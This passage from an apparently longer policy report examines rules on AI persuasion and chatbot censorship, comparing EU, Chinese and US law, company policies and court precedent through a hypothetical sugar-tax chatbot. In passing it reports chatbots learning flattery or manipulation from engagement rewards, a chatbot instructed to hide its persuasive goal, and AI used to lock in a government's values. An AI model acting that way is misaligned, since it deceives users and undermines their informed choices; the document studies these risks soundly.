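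To compare the rules people have proposed or passed, suppose a campaign group wants voters to approve a tax on sugary drinks. It takes an open-weight model and trains it to choose the replies that most increase support for the tax, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their experiments. The chatbot tells users that it is an AI and who paid for it. Everything it says is true, but it concentrates on arguments for the tax and leaves opponents to make the case against it.

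Two proposals would restrict how a chatbot adapts to its listener. Rosenberg, in *Worried About AI*, wants regulators to stop AI systems from using people's verbal and emotional reactions in real time to persuade them. Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* includes a similar call to keep conversational AI from forming "closed-loop control systems" around people. A thermostat is a simple control loop that measures the temperature and adjusts the heating until the room reaches a target. A persuasive chatbot could likewise measure a person's resistance and adjust its next message.

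Read broadly, Rosenberg's rule would forbid the tax chatbot and most other persuasive conversations with an AI, because even answering an objection uses the listener's reaction to persuade. A narrower rule could forbid only the use of the listener's facial expressions, tone of voice and other signs of emotion, but the tax chatbot could then still persuade people by text.

Noema's *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* suggests requiring that training data exclude research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. This would probably make little difference to the tax chatbot. In Hackenburg's experiments, factual arguments worked better than the psychological techniques the researchers tried, and a model could learn what worked from the conversations themselves. The rule would also make AI less useful to students and doctors who want to know about that research.

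In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, Bard (2023) proposes a much narrower ban, on using persuasive AI to get people's consent to take part in medical research. The ban would last until researchers know how to reduce the danger. Bard's reason is that the American government promised to protect research subjects after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The law already requires informed consent for such research, so the ban would protect an existing standard, whereas voters have no comparable right to hear a balanced case before they decide on a tax.

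The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes AI that causes addiction through manipulation, flattery or emotional attachment. But it states that AI must not curtail freedom of speech, and none of its principles forbids persuasion as such. The tax chatbot would comply unless it used data about its users' emotional states.

### Citizen assemblies and an influence index

The broadest detailed proposal is in Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026). Sahoo uses that term for a process in which AIs take over producing, selecting and discussing culture until it no longer mainly serves people, and people can no longer tell that this has happened. Sahoo argues that because people might not notice, governments cannot rely on consumer boycotts or elections to correct the problem and must act before new systems are in use.

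Sahoo's first step is to measure how much of culture remains under human control:

influence index = weighted average of production, selection, participation and diversity

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented, and give each part the same weight.

| Part | What it measures | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of attention going to works that people made | 0.80 | 0.80 |
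| Selection | Share of decisions about what to promote that people oversee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with other people | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture compared with human culture | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Index | Average of the four | 0.75 | 0.725 |

The index falls by only 2.5 points here, but participation falls by 10. Under Sahoo's plan, a large enough fall in any one part of the index within a year would trigger a review, and companies would have to justify their systems. Oddly, the diversity score would rise if human culture became more uniform while AI output stayed the same. Sahoo acknowledges that regulators would have to adjust the baseline if AI made human culture less diverse.

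Permanent citizen assemblies, working in 18-month cycles, would set the weights and triggers. Officials would choose members by lottery, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions, subject to court review. To keep up with AI companies, Sahoo would require a company to get approval before launching a new type of cultural AI, and to show that the AI was safe for the culture.

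Sahoo works through the example of a companion app. An assembly might worry that users would become dependent on it, or that it would displace support from relatives. Regulators could then ban false displays of intimacy, limit features that exploit loneliness and require the app to refer users in crisis to a person.

The tax chatbot would face a stricter test under this framework than under any existing Western law. Sahoo would require systems such as AI "debate partners" to identify themselves and would forbid them from exploiting social bonds to keep people engaged. The chatbot could meet both conditions. But if no assembly had approved chatbots for political campaigns, the group would have to wait for a decision even if its chatbot told the truth, and the vote on the tax might be over by then.

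Regulators would also learn little from the index about the chatbot's effect. An hour with that chatbot would lower the participation score as much as an hour with one that opposed the tax, or one that discussed football. The index measures how much of culture passes through AI, and a society could score badly without anyone's opinions having changed.

Sahoo proves that a new type of AI can do no cultural damage while it awaits approval, but this is only because nobody can use it during that time, which also means that nobody gets its benefits. Sahoo also concedes that organized interests could capture the assemblies, and that asking what a community values may freeze views that its members still dispute. If an assembly voted for more AI in its culture, Sahoo would respect that choice but keep the means to reverse it. Sahoo admits that this tension has no clean solution.

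### What does the European Union forbid?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the most important law in force on AI manipulation. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The table lists what a regulator has to establish to prove a violation, and applies each requirement to the tax chatbot and to a dishonest version that pretends to be a nurse and invents statistics about diabetes.

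| What a regulator must show | Honest chatbot | False nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No | Yes |
| Its aim or effect was to distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Probably not | Probably |
| People made a decision they would not otherwise have made | Possibly | Possibly |
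| This caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Hard to show | Hard to show |

The honest chatbot changes minds by giving people relevant facts, which should help them decide. Its one-sidedness is a weakness, but election posters are one-sided too. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also said the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which it described as being open about its aims, giving accurate information and leaving people free to choose.

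Even the false nurse might escape the ban, because of the harm test. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that the guidelines require significant adverse effects on physical or psychological health, or on financial and economic interests. A voter who supported the tax because of a false statistic might later pay more for lemonade, but a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm. The Article also concerns decisions, so it would not cover a chatbot that slowly changed people's values without leading them to any particular harmful choice. Kulveit fears that kind of change most.

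Li and colleagues object that the Act's ban misses flattery, selective framing and other subtle influence that no one designed. A chatbot may learn to tell people what they want to hear because users reward it for doing so. Li and colleagues also read "purposefully" as requiring absolute proof of a manipulative purpose. That reading seems too strict, because the Act covers distortion that is only an effect of the system and does not require anyone to have intended significant harm.

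Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, criticize the same word for a different reason. They argue that it implies a statistical system has intentions, which leads regulators to look for what the AI meant to do. They would instead ask what patterns of output the system produced and who configured it.

This alternative could be stricter for the tax chatbot. Investigators could easily find the people who trained it, and they would measure a change in users' political opinions, because the chatbot was trained to produce one. If regulators stopped considering purpose, they would need another way to distinguish manipulation from a good argument, such as checking whether the chatbot had left its users better or worse informed.

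A separate part of the Act treats AI systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums as "high-risk". If the tax went to a referendum, the chatbot would probably fall into this category. Its makers would have duties such as managing risks and keeping records, but they could still use it.

### Chatbot laws in China and the United States

Chinese and American rules on companion chatbots focus mainly on dependence, self-harm and children. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. The draft would also forbid providers to design services with the goal of controlling users' psychology, replacing their social lives or making them dependent.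 That ban comes closer than the American laws to regulating what a company optimizes an AI to do.

The draft probably wouldn't cover a plain chatbot that argued about taxes, but it might cover one with the personality of a caring friend. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also restrict content directly. They require services to uphold "core socialist values", so officials could allow a chatbot that promoted a government tax and forbid one that attacked it.

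American states have mostly required disclosure. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, companion chatbots must identify themselves as AI if a reasonable user could mistake them for a person. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours must remind users they know are children to take a break. New York requires similar reminders for users of any age. An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The tax chatbot identifies itself as an AI, so it would comply with all these laws.

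Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes treating companion chatbots more like medicines. Companies would need approval before selling new ones, and regulators could recall existing ones that caused harm. Brookings argues that several bills described as bans are really recalls, because they target specific harms, particularly to children, rather than forbidding the chatbots altogether. A recall needs evidence of injury, which regulators could look for in records of suicides or psychiatric emergencies. They would have no comparable evidence to look for if a chatbot had only convinced adults to support a tax.

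### What do AI companies forbid?

Companies can impose stricter rules on their customers than a government could impose on the public. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that developers prohibit persuasive or manipulative uses of their products, train models to be truthful and neutral, and avoid training them on naive customer feedback. A literal ban on persuasive uses would be broad enough to cover both the tax chatbot and a job applicant's request for help with a cover letter.

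OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies set a narrower rule, which prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. The tax chatbot would break this rule even though everything it says is true. Earlier that year, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its main safety framework, and said it would deal with the risk partly through restrictions like this one.

Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its rules in September 2025, replacing a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with rules against deceptive political uses and voter targeting. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, which limits them to legitimate ways of changing people's beliefs, such as giving evidence and sound arguments. An honest tax chatbot would be acceptable under these rules unless the campaign used it to target particular groups of voters.

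These differences matter less to our campaign group because it used an open-weight model. Although a company can close a customer's account, it can't shut down a copy of a model running on the customer's own computers.

### Would a ban survive in American courts?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments may regulate speech but leaves companies free to set their own rules. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that under current doctrine it protects AI-generated posts, images and other expressive content, even when they do harm, because such content contributes to public debate, unlike a car alarm or GPS directions, and because listeners have an interest in receiving ideas. The speaker doesn't have to be human, since the Supreme Court has long protected the speech of corporations. Mei regrets this result and warns that free-speech law is becoming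 a way to block government action in general.

Other scholars disagree. Mei cites Karl Manheim and Jeffrey Atik, who doubt that AI outputs are expressive acts that deserve constitutional protection. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that stage that a companion chatbot's output was speech. But the tax chatbot would be easier to defend as speech, because a group of people trained it to express their own political view.

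The most relevant precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies were buying records of what individual doctors prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont restricted this use of the data, partly because it considered the pitches too effective. The Supreme Court struck the law down and held that a state may not burden speech because it finds it too persuasive. However, Vermont had let other people use the same records for other purposes, so the law singled out particular speakers and messages. A ban on all AI optimization of belief would not have that defect.

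Courts are more lenient towards rules that ignore what people say, such as limits on loudspeaker volume, which an inspector can measure without listening to the words. A government could argue that its ban also ignores content because it would apply to every political view, but someone enforcing it would have to decide whether a chatbot was trying to change a belief. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a law can count as content-based if it defines speech by its function or purpose. If the ban counted as content-based, the government would have to show that it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

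The Court has also protected effective means of political persuasion. Colorado made it a crime to pay people to collect signatures for ballot petitions. The law still allowed volunteers, but the justices unanimously struck it down in 1988, partly because it reduced the number of voters a campaign could reach. The group behind the tax chatbot could make the same argument.

Narrower rules would have a better chance in court. The Court ruled in 1978 that states may not stop corporations from spending money on ballot measures, but it has generally accepted laws that make campaigns reveal who is paying. A state could probably require the tax campaign to report what it spent on the chatbot and tell users who funded it. Mei warns that courts may treat other disclosure rules, such as requiring platforms to explain how they rank content, as forcing companies to speak.

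Advertising for products also gets less protection than political speech, and misleading advertising gets none. So a state could much more easily punish a drinks company whose chatbot misled customers about sugar than stop the campaign's chatbot from arguing honestly for the tax.

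## Could a ban on AI optimization of belief be enforced without becoming censorship?

Regulators could probably stop a large company from training its chatbot to change political opinions, but they could do much less about a campaign group that trains a small model on its own computers. A ban could also turn into censorship, because an agency that inspects chatbots for unwanted influence is well placed to demand that they promote the views it prefers. China's government already makes companies restrict what chatbots say about politics, and the US government has begun to set political conditions for the chatbots it buys.

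### Which lessons from the past carry over?

AI is in some ways easier to police than heresy was. A program can't choose to suffer for a belief, so switching it off gives onlookers no evidence that the belief is sincere. Only a few companies build the most capable models, much as seventeenth-century England had only a few dozen printing workshops to watch.

Other features of AI make enforcement harder. Anyone with enough disk space can copy a model, whereas only a Cathar perfect could make another perfect. A company can answer users from a server abroad, as foreign presses once supplied French readers. A chatbot can also slip an argument into useful advice about a household budget, where it is harder to recognize than a television commercial.

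Switching off a chatbot also doesn't stop the people it has persuaded from spreading its ideas. Suppose it has converted 1,000 people to an idea, and each convert persuades an average of 0.5 others. They will produce 500 new converts, then 250, and about 1,000 more in total before the idea stops spreading. If the average is 1.2, the number of converts will keep growing without the chatbot. Many converts might abandon the idea within a year, since most of the opinion change in the AI experiments faded in that time, but a ban would still work best before an idea had spread widely.

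### What could an inspector see?

A company that trains a model to persuade needs a way to measure persuasion, such as the second model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to score replies. An inspector with access to the company's training code could look for a reward based on such a measure, and for the opinion surveys it relies on. These surveys are fairly distinctive, but safety researchers collect the same data to measure how dangerous a model is.

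The inspector would find no such reward if persuasion were a side effect of training for something else. Şimşek notes in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* that a model rewarded for engagement, approval or clicks may learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it. A regulator could instead test the finished chatbot by randomly assigning volunteers to use either it or a neutral one. By the usual formula, the test would need about 240 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment. It would need about 27,000 to have the same chance of detecting the covert effect, although asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce both numbers.

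Training data can be just as hard to inspect, because a small amount can change a model's slant. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model, further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. If a company mixed 6,400 such articles into ten million documents, a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Diluting the articles might also weaken their effect. The experiment measured the model's slant and did not test its power to persuade.

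A company can also steer a chatbot after training. It can add hidden instructions, choose which documents the model consults, or adjust the probability of each word as the model writes. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes the last method with a formula that amounts to this:

new probability = old probability × boost ÷ total of all the boosted probabilities

Suppose a model asked about a sugar tax stresses health in 40 percent of its answers and cost in 60 percent. Steering it by multiplying the chance of a health answer by 1.5 and the chance of a cost answer by two-thirds reverses those shares. Another model could learn the same reversed shares in training. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the two systems apart, however many answers they collect. Camargo proves that this holds generally, as long as the original model has some chance of giving each answer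 the steered version might give.

A regulator can therefore show that a chatbot leans one way without knowing why. That may be enough to enforce a rule about effects, but not to decide whether to punish the company that trained the model or the one that deployed it. Camargo offers no evidence that major providers secretly adjust word probabilities for political ends, but providers do change chatbots after training. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a particular political topic.

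Attestation could narrow down the cause. The model would run in a protected part of a computer, which would produce a signed record of the model file, hidden instructions, settings for choosing words, and code in use at a given time. An inspector could check that record against the version the company declared. Camargo points out that this would prove only which system ran, not that it was neutral or fair. A record of the model file also would not show what the company had rewarded during training.

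A large customer can already request some of this information. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo to US federal agencies, lists what they may request from AI vendors, including hidden instructions, training steps that affect accuracy, the results of bias tests and changes made by resellers. The memo advises agencies not to demand the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

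Political clients leave more ordinary evidence, such as contracts and invoices. An inspector could compare a campaign's declared spending with an AI company's billing records. Records of how often a chatbot raises a subject unprompted could reveal large-scale persuasion, as they would have with Grok. But inspectors who read the conversations would learn what citizens privately think, which is a serious danger under a repressive government.

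### How much would open-weight models limit a national ban?

These inspections would not reach a group that runs its own model. Hackenburg and colleagues made a model with only eight billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Compressed, a model of that size takes up about four gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. A country could forbid companies to publish new open-weight models, but this would also stop harmless uses, and existing copies would remain.

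Running an automated campaign is also cheap. Şimşek describes CounterCloud, an experimental system that collected articles, wrote rebuttals under fake journalists' names and replied to people on social media. It cost $400 a month to run, though this doesn't show that anyone would have believed what it wrote.

A persuader still needs an audience, and most people use a few large platforms, so regulators could require those platforms to find and remove undisclosed campaigns, as they now expect broadcasters to reject unlawful commercials. Platforms have not shown they can do this reliably. Şimşek cites an investigation by the research group AI Forensics, which found 354 TikTok accounts that had produced more than 43,000 posts, mostly AI-generated, and drawn about 4.5 billion views. TikTok had labelled less than 1.4 percent of the relevant content as AI-generated. A national ban would therefore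 probably reduce persuasion by well-known companies more than by anonymous groups.

### Do labels make AI less persuasive?

Many governments have chosen disclosure instead of a ban, but telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Older participants may have reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label.

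Earlier research was less consistent. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive. But people's ratings of an argument don't always match its effect on them, so Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly.

A label that explains what the chatbot is trying to do works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the disclosure differed.

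| What participants saw | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The simple label failed even though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. It told them little they didn't know, since at least 98 percent of participants in every group realized they were talking to an AI. Those who read the instructions, which included an order to hide the persuasive goal, argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and thought less of the campaign's methods.

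The experiment can't show whether people would grow used to such warnings. It also can't show whether they would refuse to talk to the chatbot, because participants had to exchange at least two messages with it. The issues it used were ones on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. In the e-book experiment, warning shoppers and labelling the sponsored books made little difference, so the warning may work better for political opinions than for purchases.

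Disclosing the aim would still leave half of the persuasion in place, and a campaign could lie about its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's political advertising law, which doesn't cover chatbots but makes advertisers name their sponsors and explain how they use personal data to choose an audience.

### What Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss

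A government that can regulate chatbots can also use that power to protect itself. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment before they release a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies reports in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* that 611 services had registered with the internet regulator by November 2025.

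Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave some false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

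Different training data could explain part of the gap, because Chinese websites have been censored for decades. But the gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, and Chinese models also refused many questions in English. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, which may be why it refused less. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

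A model's refusals alone are a poor measure of state control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from both Russia's Yandex and France's Mistral refused unusually often when asked about politicians. Some models' refusals were only statements that they had no information about the person.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed a better test by giving models identical political requests and changing only the setting: China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. Requests to help organize people also drew more refusals than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. King and colleagues had found the same priority in the posts that China's censors deleted in 2011.

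The models were less selective than the human censors, because they also refused some criticism that could not have helped anyone organize. Like Qing publishers, companies have reason to be too strict. But the strictest models were not the hardest to trick into answering.

### State media in the training data

A government can influence a foreign chatbot without regulating it, because companies train models on text from the web. Waight and colleagues searched a large public collection of Chinese-language web pages and found wording from state-coordinated news in 1.64 percent of them, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove this material just by blocking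 official websites.

The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models asked in the local language tended to give more favourable answers about governments with tighter control of the media. This is a correlation, and people who write in those languages may also have different views. Messing, who co-wrote the study, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than those originally tested.

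State-controlled outlets also benefit when independent ones keep their articles out of AI training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined English-language web data used to train AI. Among pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under government control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump occurred mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect the data.

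Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent. The increase is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Controlled outlets have a far larger share in some smaller languages. For example, state media supply 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues also found that when a model consulted a country's state media while answering, its answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's position.

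Developers can filter out propaganda, but someone has to decide what counts as propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European model, defends filtering out Russian state propaganda partly by citing a Latvian regulator's restrictions on Russian state-linked websites. The filter may well make the model more accurate about Ukraine, but it also shows how a government's ban on a news outlet can help justify keeping that outlet's claims out of an AI.

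### American demands for neutral chatbots

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that uses the government's power as a customer. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. But it also calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, so it singles out a viewpoint while demanding neutrality. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* questions what a ban on such "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice.

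The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into contract terms that December. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the requirements in its purchasing guidance in May, and the Pentagon followed in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

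These rules are much narrower than China's. They cover only what the government buys, and a company can decline the contract and still sell its chatbot to the public. The government, as a customer, is also entitled to want accurate answers. But a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions might change the one everybody uses. The memo lets agencies ask which changes a company made to comply with foreign governments' rules, but it doesn't list changes made to satisfy the American government among the things they can ask about.

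### What if governments exempt themselves?

A ban on AI persuasion would probably have exceptions, such as for public health campaigns or national security. The Office of Management and Budget memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. A similar exemption from a persuasion ban could cover military influence campaigns.

Suppose a government's chatbot and its opponents' chatbot each talk to the same tenth of voters, and each moves them 13 points in opposite directions. If the effects cancel out, average opinion doesn't change, but a ban on only the opponents' chatbot would move it 1.3 points towards the government. The American ban on cigarette commercials had a similar side effect, reducing anti-smoking messages, but exempting the government would be worse because the government would also write the rules and could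 prosecute its competitors.

### Could AI make suppression cheaper and longer-lasting?

Censors, including those who compiled the Index, have always had more to read than they could manage. Checking a million messages at ten seconds each would take a person almost 2,800 hours, but a language model can check many at once. In a 2025 campaign described by Pan and Xu, China's internet regulator said companies had improved their models' ability to block politically sensitive content by its meaning. Such a filter can catch criticism that contains no forbidden words.

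People may also find it harder to notice what a chatbot leaves out. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user sees a refusal. A restriction trained into a model's weights is present in every copy, including those run abroad. Users can sometimes remove it with further training, so open weights can weaken censorship as well as spread it.

Many past campaigns failed because of the people who ran them. French judges sympathized with Protestants, Malesherbes let banned books appear, and Mary I died before her officials could finish. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could remove these weaknesses if it could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A government could then replace officials who have doubts and ambitions with AI systems that share its aims.

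Such a government could store an exact description of its values in many places, with error correction to prevent accidental changes. When an AI official faced an unfamiliar decision, the government could consult a fresh copy of that official that had learned nothing since its creation. It could also consult many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority, so that a few whose values had drifted would not change the decision. In principle, it could enforce the same doctrine for millions of years.

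*AGI and Lock-in* argues that this is feasible but does not claim that it is likely. It requires reliable methods of giving AI the intended values, which nobody has yet, and a government that no rival can overthrow. Its rulers would also have to want any later change in their own opinions to have no effect. Much weaker AI could still remove one old check on persecution, the state's need for thousands of willing informers and clerks.

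### Could safeguards keep a ban from becoming censorship?

Supporters of regulation can reply that these dangers call for limiting governments rather than leaving AI persuasion unregulated. A law could ban ministries from using the methods it bans for everyone else, and require companies to publish every government request to change a chatbot's answers. Governments would have a reason to resist these rules. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that officials may want chatbots to build support for useful policies, but revealing that aim made the chatbot they tested less persuasive and its sponsor less popular.

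Rules could also govern how a chatbot persuades, regardless of what it argues for. Şimşek distinguishes harmful methods, such as deception and hidden influence, from harmful results, such as false beliefs. To punish false beliefs, a regulator has to decide which political claims are true, whereas a regulator who checks whether a campaign hid its sponsor or the chatbot's instructions can usually treat both sides of a tax debate alike. A rule about methods would not catch an honest chatbot that was extremely persuasive, so people who fear persuasion itself would find it too weak.

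An independent regulator could still apply a neutral rule unfairly. Outsiders could test for this by submitting pairs of complaints that differ only in which political side they accuse, much as Liu and colleagues tested chatbots. Courts could review the regulator's decisions, and the law could expire unless legislators renewed it. The American procurement memo lapses after two years unless the budget office that wrote it extends it.

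Independence can also erode without a change in the law. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's supposedly independent AI safety centre, part of the Commerce Department, were reporting to the White House after a request to do so informally. This isn't evidence that anyone changed a test result. But if the same centre could decide which chatbots were too persuasive, companies would have good reason to care what the White House thought of their chatbots' answers.
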